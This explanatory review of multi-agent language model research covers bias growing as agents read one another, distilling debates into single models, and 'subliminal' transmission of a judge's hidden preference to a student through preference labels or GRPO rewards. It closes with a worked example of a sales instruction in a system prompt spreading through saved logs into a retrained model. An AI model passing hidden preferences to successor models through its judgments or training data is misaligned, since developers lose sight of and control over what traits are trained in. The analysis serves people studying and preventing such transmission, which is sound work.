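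In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) had agents divide probability among three candidates, for example for an organ transplant, who differed in age, gender and race. The probabilities became more unequal as agents read one another's reasons, and a chain of four DeepSeek-V3 agents tended to favour younger people, women and Black people. In a fully connected network, inequality after four rounds was 2.04 times that of the first agent for GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 times for a mixture of the two. Mixing the models reduced the growth compared with GPT-4o-mini alone but did not stop it. However, at least one of the prompts told the agent to consider age, race and gender. The inequality measure also gives the same score whether a group settles firmly on a random candidate or always picks the youngest.

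The studies can be reconciled if the effect of dense connections depends on how the bias starts. When it starts with one agent, the others can outvote that agent with their independent answers, but when all the agents already lean the same way, each extra message looks like further support. The different measures probably matter too, since a minority of biased agents doesn't show up in a majority vote, while Nguyen's measure includes every biased agent. A direct test would plant a bias in some groups and let it arise by itself in others, using the same questions and measure for both.

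### Training one model on a group's record

A developer can train a single model on what a group of models wrote, which avoids running the whole group on every question. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate problems for up to three rounds, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained student models in three ways. The first used the solutions as they were. The second used several solutions to each problem that took different approaches. For the third, they trained another model to score reasoning steps by how well they fitted the debate's conclusion, then trained the student by reinforcement learning on those scores.

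On average across the experiments, the students gained 4.8% over the untrained models and did slightly worse than the full debate, but the results varied widely. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, after training on debates about similar problems.

| Student and debating model | Before | Solutions as written | Varied solutions | Scored steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
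| Qwen3-0.6B, from Qwen3-32B | 41.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, from Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemma-7B, from Qwen3-32B | 51.1 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, from Qwen3-32B | 75.3 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, from Qwen3-32B | 88.2 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, from Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 88.4 |

The solutions as written lowered the scores of two of the five students that learned from the larger model. Gemma-7B gained a lot, but its teachers were much stronger, and ordinary solutions from one of them might have helped just as much. The last row is the best test of what the debate added, because the debaters were copies of the student. The best method gained 0.2 points there, which could easily be due to chance. A model that already solves 88% of problems has little room to improve on this test, so harder problems might produce a different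 result.

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, came closer to isolating the group's contribution, and on harder work. Their method uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, in every role:

1. The model writes a workflow prompt that divides a research task among subagents and specifies what each must report back.
2. Copies of the model carry out the task, compare the result with the best one so far and revise the workflow.
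3. The model ranks several runs of the best workflow, and the researchers keep the highest-ranked.
4. They delete the workflow prompt from the records and fine-tune the model on the rest.

This is context distillation with a whole group as the teacher. On three test tasks, a strong outside model judged a student trained on the group's records to be better than the original model in 68.3% of comparisons. The figure was 64.0% for a control student trained on records of the same model working alone, with about 1.4 times as much training text. Training on the group's records seems to have helped more, but the control student made most of the same improvement without a group, and three tasks are too few to draw a firm conclusion from a difference of about four percentage points.

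After a second cycle, the model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original model's on four public research benchmarks. That ratio also rises when a model writes less, so it doesn't directly measure ability. Still, the model trained on its own text for two cycles without collapsing, and selection may be part of the reason. Lee and colleagues also left out one of their nine training tasks because the search had found no workflow that beat the reference.

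Other projects filter their training data even more heavily. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) reports that Chain-of-Agents used four stages of filtering to remove trivial and incorrect cases from the records of a group of models, which left 16,433 for training.

### Preferences passed on by a judge

A model can influence a student without writing any of its training data. Developers often have one model judge another's answers, then train on those judgments. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that a teacher can pass on a trait by choosing among existing answers. Two studies from 2026 went further by having the student write all the text itself.

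In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for five continuations of each list of numbers. A second copy of the model, acting as judge, measured how much more probable each continuation became when the judge's prompt said that it loved cats. The continuation with the largest increase was marked as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. The student then trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation. Each pair gave the student only one bit of information from the judge, namely which continuation was better.

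The student's preference for cats rose 5.5 points above that of a control student whose judge had a neutral prompt. When the researchers swapped the labels, it fell 7.9 points below the control. Students trained in the usual way, on lists written by a teacher that preferred cats, gained 6.5 points on the same test, so labels were about as effective as text for cats. Labels were more effective for lions, with a gain of 9.5 points compared with 1.4 for text, and the effect was weakest for pandas. A second round of writing, judging and training strengthened the preference in some cases.

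This design amplifies the judge's preference, because it subtracts the score the judge would have given without the preference. Ordinary training uses the whole score. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested that case with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The student makes eight attempts at each prompt, and the judge gives each attempt c a score r(c). The program converts it to

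A(c) = [r(c) − group average] / group standard deviation

and makes attempts with a positive A more probable. The students were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was usually a copy of the student's own original model with a preference for one animal, and its score was the probability it gave the list. For comparison, a second student with the same starting weights trained under a judge that preferred another animal.

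The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, kind of list, pair of animals and way of giving the judge its preference. Two failed an initial check because the student wrote too few valid lists. The judge's preference passed to the student in 18 of the other 46, though one of those 18 was just outside the usual 5% limit on false discoveries.

Most of these effects were small. The odds of giving one animal's name rather than the other's differed between the two students by a factor of about 1.06 in the median case and about 1.18 in the largest. If one student were equally likely to give either name, a factor of 1.06 would mean the other gave one of the names 51.5% of the time. When the researchers sampled answers in 12 combinations, the choice of animal appeared to change in two, but neither change remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

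The effect does come from the judge's preference, however. When the researchers gave both students the average of the two judges' scores in two of the combinations, the difference between the students disappeared, although training still changed them as much as before. To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference by

η Σ A(c) k(c), summed over the attempts

where η is the learning rate and k(c) is how much the student's preference rises when attempt c becomes more probable. A judge's preference gets through only if it favours lists with a high k. Judges of invented words tended to favour letters from their animal's name, and judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal. Judges from the other model family, or with 8 billion parameters, also scored lists differently according to their preferred animal. But they favoured different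 lists from the ones that moved the student, and none of them produced an established effect.

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, six of 12 combinations showed an effect. The student moved towards the judge's preference in four and away from it in two, so a developer can't assume that the student will resemble the judge. Where the choices implied by the student's answer probabilities shifted towards the judge's preference, the shift was at most one percentage point.

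The two studies found effects of different sizes mainly because Magistrali and colleagues subtracted the part of a judge's effect on the scores that was the same whichever animal it preferred. In Kim and Choi's design, that shared part was at least 96% of the effect, and removing it leaves almost pure preference. Both studies used the probabilities the judge gave to the student's text. Many developers instead ask the judge to write a verdict, which may carry less of its preference.

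### One message from prompt to training data

Each experiment so far tests one or two steps, but a real system can combine all of the steps. Suppose the pump maker's assistant now plans jobs for other agents. Its system prompt still includes an instruction to recommend the company's own pumps, so it names them in 60% of its plans instead of 10%. In one plan it writes, "Use our 6-hour pump for the second tank."

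A second agent reads the message and calculates the filling time. If it sees only this plan, as in a chain, it will probably accept the choice of pump. If several agents first choose a pump independently and then vote, a single message has less influence, unless they all have the same instruction. The message's label can also matter, since some models treat an assistant's earlier answer differently from a document or a tool's output. None of this changes the models' weights, and without a log the effect would end with the job.

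The system does keep a log, and a reviewing model decides which jobs are good enough to save for training. Say it has a slight preference for the company's pumps and keeps 80% of the jobs that use them and 60% of the others. The share of saved jobs that name the company's pumps is then

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 67%

A reviewer that checked only whether the tank filled on time would leave the share at 60%, as long as the company's pumps were no better or worse than others. This test doesn't depend on a model's preferences. Where only a model can judge, Kim and Choi's results support using a judge from a different model family than the student. They also suggest checking, before training, how the judge's scores change when its prompt states a preference and then the opposite one.

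Next, the developer deletes the system prompt and trains a copy of the same model on the saved jobs. If the copy learns to match them, it will name the company's pumps 67% of the time without being told to. Lee and colleagues deleted their workflow prompt to get this kind of effect, so that the model would divide up work without being told. A developer who wants the workflow but not the sales instruction has to remove the sales instruction before the agents run, because the saved jobs will otherwise train the copy to follow both, even if both are deleted afterwards.

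A hidden trace of the preference could remain in the log even after the messages that name the company's pumps are deleted. A student with a different base model is less likely to pick up that trace, but if the messages stay in, it can learn the preference from them like any other model.

The trained copy then becomes the planner and writes the next log. With the same reviewer, each round of selection multiplies the odds of naming the company's pumps by 0.8/0.6, so the share of plans that name them rises from 67% to 73% and then to 78%, even though the instruction is gone. Keeping logs from before the instruction, or plans that people wrote, in the training data would keep the share lower.
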